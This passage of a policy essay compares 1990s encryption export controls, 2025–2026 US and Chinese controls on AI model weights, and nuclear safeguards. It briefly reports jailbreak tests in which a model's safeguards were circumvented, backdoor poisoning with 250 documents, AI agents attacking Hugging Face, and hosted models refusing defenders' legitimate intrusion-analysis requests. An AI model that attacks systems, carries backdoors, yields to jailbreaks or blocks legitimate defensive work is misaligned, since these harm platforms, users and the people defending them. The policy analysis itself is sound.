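In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein on 6 May 1999. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression under the First Amendment. It therefore treated the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow. The majority found the rules unconstitutional because they gave officials unlimited discretion, let them delay a final decision indefinitely and did not require them to defend a refusal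 in court.

The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not find that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the version a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who exported it had no interest in discussing it. One judge in the majority saw some merit in this view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

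The ruling never became a lasting precedent. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court sent the case back to the trial judge in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 the judge, who had ruled for him in 1996 and 1997, found that Bernstein no longer had standing, the legal stake a person needs to sue.

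Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. On 4 April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court said that judges would still have to consider what the code could do, and that national security might outweigh the right to publish it. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to a lower court to examine the new version.

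The Sixth Circuit has not withdrawn that opinion, so it carries more legal weight than the better-known Bernstein ruling. Neither court went as far as the common summary, "code is speech", and neither decided whether the government may restrict object code. That unanswered question is a major obstacle to applying the rulings to model weights.

### Access for the determined, delay for everyone else

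One reading is that the controls failed because encryption code and competing products were widely available abroad. A foreign government, company or criminal who wanted strong encryption in 1997 could download PGP or buy a product from another country. Denning describes a foreign add-on that gave users of the exported 40-bit Netscape and Microsoft browsers a 128-bit connection. The export limit had little effect on people willing to make a small effort.

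Diffie and Landau accept that the government could not stop publication, but they argue that it held back the use of encryption in ordinary products for years. A typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad. Security had to be designed into a product from the start, and selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad was expensive. Selling a separate version also showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore built only what they could export, so Americans got weaker security too, even though no law limited what they could use at home. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

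The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which were on the other side of the dispute, gives their account some support. It also found that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Encryption was not widely used at the time. According to Denning, only 10% of about 650,000 public websites offered encrypted connections in December 1996.

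It is much harder to say how much of that was due to export controls. The web was young, encryption was awkward to use and many customers didn't ask for it. Diffie and Landau themselves say that companies would have paid for separate versions if enough Americans had wanted better security. Nobody can compare the industry with a similar one that was free to export, so any figure for the years of delay is largely guesswork. Critics of the controls also had a reason to emphasise the effect at home, since it made the policy look worse to American voters.

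Still, the delay argument seems right about the direction of the effect. The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different users. Controls did little to stop a determined buyer, but they probably kept encryption from many people who would have used it if it had come with their computer. Delaying those people was valuable to the NSA because it could search traffic that was mostly unencrypted. The controls were much less useful against a capable enemy, who had good reason to look for stronger encryption.

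### The weak keys that remained in 2015

The delay continued to weaken web security long after the rules changed. In the 1990s, programmers added weak "export-grade" settings to web software so that domestic and exported products could communicate. A browser and a server normally agree on the strongest encryption method they both support, but many servers still accepted the export-grade settings in 2015, even though companies had been free to export stronger ones for fifteen years.

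Researchers disclosed two attacks on these settings that year. In the FREAK attack, announced in March, someone who could alter traffic between a browser and a server could force them to use a 512-bit RSA key. RSA, a public-key method, needs much longer keys than DES for comparable strength, and by 2015 a 512-bit key could be broken with rented computers. FREAK relied on programming errors that made some browsers accept a weak key they hadn't requested. Logjam, announced in May, forced connections to use a weak form of Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, but exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. After a week of preparatory calculation, the Logjam team could break individual connections in about a minute. The team estimated that the attack worked against about 7% of the most popular websites with encrypted connections.

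The researchers showed that the attacks were possible but did not show that criminals had used them. Programmers share the blame, because they could have removed the old settings years earlier. But they had added those settings only because of the export limit, and the people put at risk in 2015 included Americans whom the limit was meant to protect.

The United States still restricts encryption exports to embargoed countries, and companies still need licences to sell certain network equipment and code-breaking tools to many foreign governments. In the 2000 fiscal year the Bureau of Export Administration processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption, 37% fewer than the year before. It approved 842, refused nine and returned the rest without a decision. After the 2000 rule, developers who published encryption source code online only had to notify the government. Since 2021 they haven't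 had to notify it if the code uses standard cryptography.

### Why the government gave way

Foreign availability doesn't explain when the controls gave way, although it was the best-known argument against them. Surveys had been finding foreign encryption products since 1993, and in 1996 Clinton explicitly allowed officials to disregard them. The controls probably encouraged some of this supply by giving foreign companies such as Brokat a market without strong American competitors. Free software made the problem worse because, once an operating system's source code was public, programmers abroad could add strong encryption to it themselves, and the US government had no single company to hold responsible.

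Commercial demand does more to explain why the policy changed in 1999. Online shopping and banking had made encryption essential to companies that once treated it as an extra. A bill to relax the controls, known as SAFE, gained 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half of its members. It passed through five committees, although two rewrote it to keep strict controls. Supporters didn't have the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. But the administration announced its own relaxation as the bill headed for a vote, and so kept the power to change the rules later. Gore was also running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

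Litigation had a smaller effect, mainly on source code. The Bernstein ruling came four months before Gore's announcement and might have led to a Supreme Court defeat for the government. The new rule made it much easier to publish source code, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his program. This helped the government avoid a decision that would have limited its powers permanently. The courts were much less of a threat to the controls that most of the industry cared about, those on commercial products.

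The government also came to depend on strong encryption for its own defence. The armed forces were trying to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and if export rules kept that software's encryption weak, they would have to pay for special versions. Meanwhile, 16 experts studied encryption policy for 18 months for the National Research Council. Thirteen of them received security clearances, and many critics expected the group to support the controls. In their 1996 report, the experts concluded that the wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm and that companies should be able to export DES products easily.

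This defensive value helps explain why the controls did not return. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new restrictions on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress backed him. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, point out that the NSA had approved the 2000 changes knowing that they would make some traffic unreadable. The agency was losing access to other people's messages, but the same encryption products protected American banks, companies and government offices. Few dual-use technologies protect their users so directly, so governments have less reason to give up controls on most of the others.

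## Export licences for model weights

American export law covers software and technical information as well as physical goods, so a company may need a licence to send a file abroad. The rules that once applied to encryption programs can therefore apply to a model's weights. Officials reviewing an application consider who will receive the item, in which country and for what purpose. Giving a controlled file to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export.

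Publishing an item usually takes it outside this system, because American rules generally exempt software and information that anyone can obtain. A licensing office could hardly vet the recipients of a public file. But the exemption is a policy choice. The government once required a licence to post encryption source code online, and it could try the same with weights. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting the open weights then available, but wanted the government to keep the ability to do so, as Matthew Eitel reported for CEPA, a foreign policy institute.

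### The rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports and also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, companies needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and officials would normally refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. The threshold was 10^26 operations (individual calculations) during training. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in data centres built around AI chips of American origin.

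The rule left out open models, as Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out. A company might need a licence to store its weights in a foreign data centre, but not to publish them for the whole world. This difference reflects what licensing can do, even though it looks perverse. Officials can assess a named data centre, but to license publication they would have to decide whether anyone at all should have the model.

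In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Congress should have received. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, as part of a new rule mainly about remote access to chips. During those eighteen months, officials could have started enforcing 4E091, the entry covering model weights, without issuing a new rule.

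### The letters of June 2026

The Commerce Department used a different power against the American company Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the department sent it an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter reportedly relied on military-intelligence end-use controls, which depend on what a recipient might do with an item.

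A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions when the National Law Review described the episode later that month. The department never published either letter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could cut off foreign customers and restore their access just as easily. If Anthropic had published the weights on release day, the department could still have stopped it from distributing more copies or helping foreign users, but the order would not have affected copies already downloaded.

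The legal basis for restricting a hosted model is less clear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that renting out computing capacity is not subject to export rules, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. By similar reasoning, a customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model. The guidance concerned cloud computing generally, and the department has not explained how its June letters fit with it. The government's legal claim may therefore have been weakest for hosted models, where it had the most practical control. Handing over weights is more obviously an export, but the government can't reverse it afterwards.

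Cutting off customers also gives them a reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the power to cut off access would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies.

### China's draft catalogue of October 2026

China has proposed licences for the weights themselves. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the tests for large models. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that met any one of these:

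- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that the compute test would not have covered any Chinese model released by 20 October. The most compute-intensive used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters.

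The two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model is active for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. One of the four large models is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, the total would be 6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 4.3 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

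A developer could avoid the parameter test by making its next model slightly smaller. The ranking test is harder to plan for because it can cover overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on one index within two months, so a model could need a licence when it is finished but not a few months later.

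The draft exempts online services, so a Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The company would need a licence to install the model on infrastructure abroad, although it might get one automatically if it owned the cloud service there. The Commerce Department did almost the reverse in its June letters, cutting off foreign users even though they never received the weights.

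AI technology already in the public domain, through open-source release or academic papers, would also be exempt. New open releases would need a licence if they met one of the tests, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically. The ministry says companies could essentially export as soon as they filed, according to answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). If officials keep this promise, they will mostly be recording open releases. However, Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI whom Shivam cites, thought it unclear what the process would mean in practice. The promise does not cover technologies on the prohibited list, such as AI systems that generate malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure.

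One requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that registration is not a licence. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases, but the ministries have not settled which activities count.

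The consultation ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the changes as a proposal.

The draft may already have affected what companies publish. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the ministries published the draft, which is too soon to have changed its training data in response. But the ministries had consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known what the draft would propose. Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons for withholding its weights,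 since a company can charge for access to a model that nobody can download. The draft also gives developers some reason to publish weights quickly, because those published before the catalogue is final would be exempt. Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights during the consultation.

Neither government's rules would recall copies already held abroad, so foreign companies could keep running the Chinese models they have downloaded. A halt to new releases would still affect them over time, because a downloaded model doesn't improve without further training and would fall behind newer closed models. The companies could avoid this if another developer published something as good.

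### Proposals to bar Chinese models from the United States

In early 2025 US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI models from China and exporting American ones there, including open models. In July 2026 US policymakers were again considering measures that could in effect prevent Americans from using Chinese open models.

An import ban on a foreign model would protect American users from its supplier, but it would not keep the model away from foreign attackers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* sets out the security concerns. In a 2025 test by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Other researchers found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents could plant a backdoor in a model, though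 there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has done this. The institute does not propose a ban, but wants Congress to give American AI companies some protection from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule.

Businesses objected quickly. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that a ban would raise American startups' costs while their foreign competitors kept access. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies defended open weights as good for competition and security. Nvidia had an obvious interest because it sells the chips that run these models.

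JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, described both letters for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. He asked how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a startup's improved version hosted in Europe. These difficulties are serious because by mid-2026 about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Qwen. A ban would be easy to evade unless it covered derivatives, and officials would then have to determine which model each one was built from. Schnapper-Casteras would prefer the government to prosecute fraud and theft, and to refuse to buy models it distrusts.

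### Whether weights are speech

An American restriction on publishing weights could also face a challenge under the First Amendment. The encryption rulings left open whether object code has the same protection as source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are more like object code, because even an expert can't understand a model by reading billions of numbers, and people share weights mainly so that computers can run them.

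The court in *Junger* reasoned that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein also repeats an objection to this reasoning from Orin Kerr, another legal scholar, who argues that a padlock isn't speech even though letting someone take it apart may be the best way to explain how it works.

The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla took the other side in a comment to the government that other civil-society groups and academics also signed. They warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights restricted protected speech and hindered scientific discussion. Their case seems strongest for research, because scientists who study how a model works need its weights and may publish an altered version so that colleagues can check a result. Rozenshtein accepts that weights resemble scientific data in some ways, but thinks their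 main use as instructions to a machine matters more.

He allows for some exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, much as they do to play a video game, though he notes that most can use a hosted one. A ban on running Chinese weights at home would come closer to violating that right than an export licence would. Someone might also distribute weights to protest against regulation.

Even if weights are speech, the government could successfully defend a licensing requirement in court. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that the source code of a DVD-decoding program was protected speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order addressed what the program did. A court applying that approach to weights would ask whether the restriction served an important purpose without limiting more speech than necessary. Foreign availability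 could then weaken the government's case, because officials would find it harder to justify stopping an American from publishing a model if people could download an equivalent from China.

### How far the comparison with cryptography holds

AI models differ from encryption software most in how hard it is to make an equivalent independently. One doctoral student could write an encryption program, but training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. The National Law Review estimates that the United States and China hold roughly 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. If both countries withheld their new models, most others could not replace them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, a foreign company can copy the original, whereas in the 1990s a company that could not buy American encryption had to find or write a substitute. Controls on closed models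 also lose much of their value when an open equivalent appears, which for cyber skills has recently taken about four to seven months.

Leading AI models also have far fewer suppliers than encryption products did. Hoffman and colleagues found encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. Stanford University's AI Index counts 59 notable AI models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. In the 1990s American negotiators needed the cooperation of dozens of governments, many of them allies. For the leading AI models they would mainly need the cooperation of China, which may be harder to get. If only one of the two countries restricts its models, the other's developers can take the customers, as Brokat did when American banking software came with weak encryption.

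Commercial demand is a closer match to the encryption case of the 1990s. By April 2026, Chinese models handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, according to the Manhattan Institute. By mid-year the National Law Review put the figure at roughly 61%. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so these shares probably overstate Chinese models' use elsewhere. In the 1990s, software makers wanted to export their own encryption products. The leading American AI companies, by contrast, keep their best weights private, so they would lose little from a ban on publishing weights and might gain from a ban on free Chinese competitors. The opposition in July came largely from companies that build on open models or sell the computers to run them.

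As with encryption, export controls could also weaken products at home. If a Chinese developer removes hacking skills from a model to make it easier to publish abroad, Chinese users who download it will get the weakened version too.

Open weights have some value for defence, though the case is less clear than for encryption. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, staff asked hosted frontier models for help analysing the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff finished the work by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own servers. Attackers can use open models too. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Strong encryption mostly made it harder for governments to read people's messages, whereas a model with hacking skills can help someone break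 into other people's systems. Developers can also help defenders without publishing weights, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Such an arrangement would have helped Hugging Face in July only if, before the attack began, it had already had access to a model that would accept its requests.

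## Nuclear controls that moved from knowledge to material

The United States first tried to control nuclear weapons through secrecy, as it later did with cryptography. Before any government had a bomb project, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish their work on fission, the splitting of atoms that releases nuclear energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, was much more secretive, but Soviet spies infiltrated it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

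By then some American officials were looking for a control that would still work once other countries knew how to build a bomb. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share to 20% or more takes an enrichment plant. Reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant must then separate from the used fuel.

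### From the Smyth report to Atoms for Peace

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the basic science and how the project was organised, but left out how to design a weapon. Officials wanted to draw a clear line between what project staff could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Other governments already knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and they learned from the Smyth report which ways of making fissile material had worked.

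The Acheson-Lilienthal report, issued by a State Department committee in March 1946, proposed a different approach. It assumed that other countries would learn the science, and concentrated on the raw materials that any bomb programme would need. It expressed doubt that inspectors could police national programmes, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can look much like one that makes bomb material. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country found running such a plant itself would then be in violation, and nobody would have to prove what the plant was for.

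Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one study Hatz reviews, Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, since only the United States had the bomb.

President Eisenhower took almost the opposite approach in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953. The United States would help other countries use nuclear energy if they promised to keep it peaceful. It declassified much of its reactor science and supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, many of them fuelled with highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, would check that nobody diverted the material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire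 them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards.

### What three physicists worked out from public sources

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy still gave by seeing whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The "Nth country" was whichever state got the bomb next.

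The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified government records, describes how the experiment worked. The laboratory started with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature, use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid all contact with classified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that they couldn't tell from a supervisor's expression that they were on the right track.

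The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at the laboratory, told them their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion. The device would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

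Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment tested only the design stage. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have designed it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But a government could probably find three people that good. Getting the plutonium would have been much harder. An appendix to the laboratory's report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred employees.

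### The *Progressive* case and what secrecy still protects

American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. This is why the three physicists needed security clearances to see their own work. In 1979 the government tried to apply the rule to *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, was a journalist without a clearance who had relied on public documents and interviews.

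A federal judge blocked the article in March 1979. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its right to free speech, but thought a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, other people pieced together much of the same material. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison published a letter on the subject by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. As in the Dutch dispute over the bird flu paper, the courts never settled whether the government could require secrecy.

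Nuclear secrecy is still useful. The three physicists at Livermore thought their own design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Test results and the judgement of experienced designers are therefore still worth protecting. Frank argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. How to make the material is also worth keeping secret, because producing it is the most expensive part of the work.

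The Energy Department still withholds most of the Livermore report, including the list of public sources the physicists consulted. Anyone could read those publications, but finding out which ones mattered took skill. *Deep Ignorance* withholds its sorted collection of biology papers for a similar reason.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards work much like an audit. A plant's operator divides the plant into areas, measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes inventory. The operator reports the results through its government, and IAEA inspectors check the records and take their own measurements.

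For each area, the inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between what the books show and what the stocktaking finds:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At most reactors, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. A plant that handles powders and liquids will nearly always have some MUF, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

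The IAEA measures a possible loss of nuclear material in "significant quantities". Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the planned capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant. It starts the year with 300 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, so the books show 400 kg. If the stocktaking finds 360 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

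The missing 40 kg may mean nothing, because it is well within normal measurement error. The glossary gives 1% as the expected measurement uncertainty for this kind of plant, and 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 1% is one standard deviation, so honest operators will exceed it fairly often. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less, inspectors have to ignore any MUF below about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A theft would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of setting off that alarm.

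If the plant took stock every month and the 1% figure still held, the uncertainty would fall to about 6.7 kg. But a loss would still have to reach about 22 kg in one month for inspectors to be that confident of noticing it, and somebody could take a little at a time. Accounting alone therefore can't show that nobody has stolen a bomb's worth of plutonium from a large plant.

Inspectors cover the gap by monitoring the physical barriers around the material. They seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras where material could leave. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no breaks, inspectors can trust their earlier measurements without repeating them, which they call continuity of knowledge. They also check that the plant matches its declared design, in case someone has added another way to take material out.

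Inspectors need to check nuclear material more often the closer it is to use in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Starting from plutonium in used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

IAEA inspectors spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field and visit over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The agency draws safeguards conclusions for 179 states, but they don't all accept the same checks. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, cover only particular items and facilities. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon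 states (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) voluntarily offer selected facilities for inspection. Much of the world's weapons material is therefore outside the safeguards system.

### Supplier lists and the removal of civilian uranium

States that export nuclear equipment keep "trigger lists" of items, such as reactors and enrichment machines, that they supply only if the buyer accepts safeguards, so the sale triggers the checks. The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, published the first list in 1974. That year India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

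A newer agreement, the Additional Protocol, also requires states to report exports of listed equipment and materials, some of them only above a threshold. For example, a state must report reactor-grade graphite only if it sends more than 30 tonnes to one country within 12 months. This threshold spares ordinary industrial users of graphite the paperwork.

Governments have also tried to take back highly enriched uranium that they once spread deliberately. Since 1978 the United States has helped convert research reactors to low-enriched fuel, and both it and Russia have taken back fuel they supplied. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2023, down from more than 50 in 1992. Some of the remaining stocks are small but take years to deal with. In 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project in Japan, Norway was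 working to dilute its last highly enriched uranium, and Belgium promised to reduce civilian use where technically and economically feasible.

### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but in the 1980s it secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at a site that inspectors visited regularly, but they checked the material Iraq had declared and had little authority to look elsewhere. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader access.

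In response, the IAEA began a reform in 1993, called Programme 93+2, to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The IAEA could make some of the changes under existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers. The Additional Protocol of 1997 provided these powers, giving inspectors more information and access to more places in states that accept it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also added a list of dual-use equipment in 1992, because Iraq had bought much of what it needed as ordinary industrial goods.

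Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exposed a different gap. In the 1970s he took designs for centrifuges for enriching uranium from his employer in the Netherlands and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had some parts made in Malaysia, which was not in the suppliers' group. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment bound for Libya, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December.

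Khan's customers didn't need to obtain bomb material from a monitored plant if they could make their own. They still needed knowledge, mainly of how to enrich uranium. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such exports and to outlaw helping private groups get these weapons. This extended the duty well beyond the suppliers' group, though many governments had few officials who could enforce it.

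In North Korea, inspectors detected a false declaration, but governments couldn't make the country comply. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. It refused further access and threatened to leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

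The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test. In 2009 it also declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT, and encouraged suppliers to demand their equipment back from any state that leaves. These measures make leaving less attractive, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

In Iran, inspectors have lost track of material they had already measured. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran would probably enrich it to about 90% before using it in a weapon.

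On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026.

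Iran has since let inspectors into only the Bushehr power plant, which the attacks did not damage. At the board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The attacks had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but Iran has not said what happened to the enriched uranium. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that month that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). This does not mean that Iran is making a bomb, and there is no public proof that it is.

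Iran had been restricting inspections for years before the attacks. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under a 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. As a result, inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and the IAEA (2025) says it can't fill that gap in the record. If Iran has hidden both centrifuges and the 60% uranium, the damage to its known plants is less reassuring.

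Iran says it can't allow normal inspections under threat of attack. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA can't demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors doesn't depend on such a condemnation. But its fear has some basis, because an accurate record of where a state keeps its uranium could also help anyone planning to bomb it. Lamberth and Scharre's warning about openness and targeting applies here.

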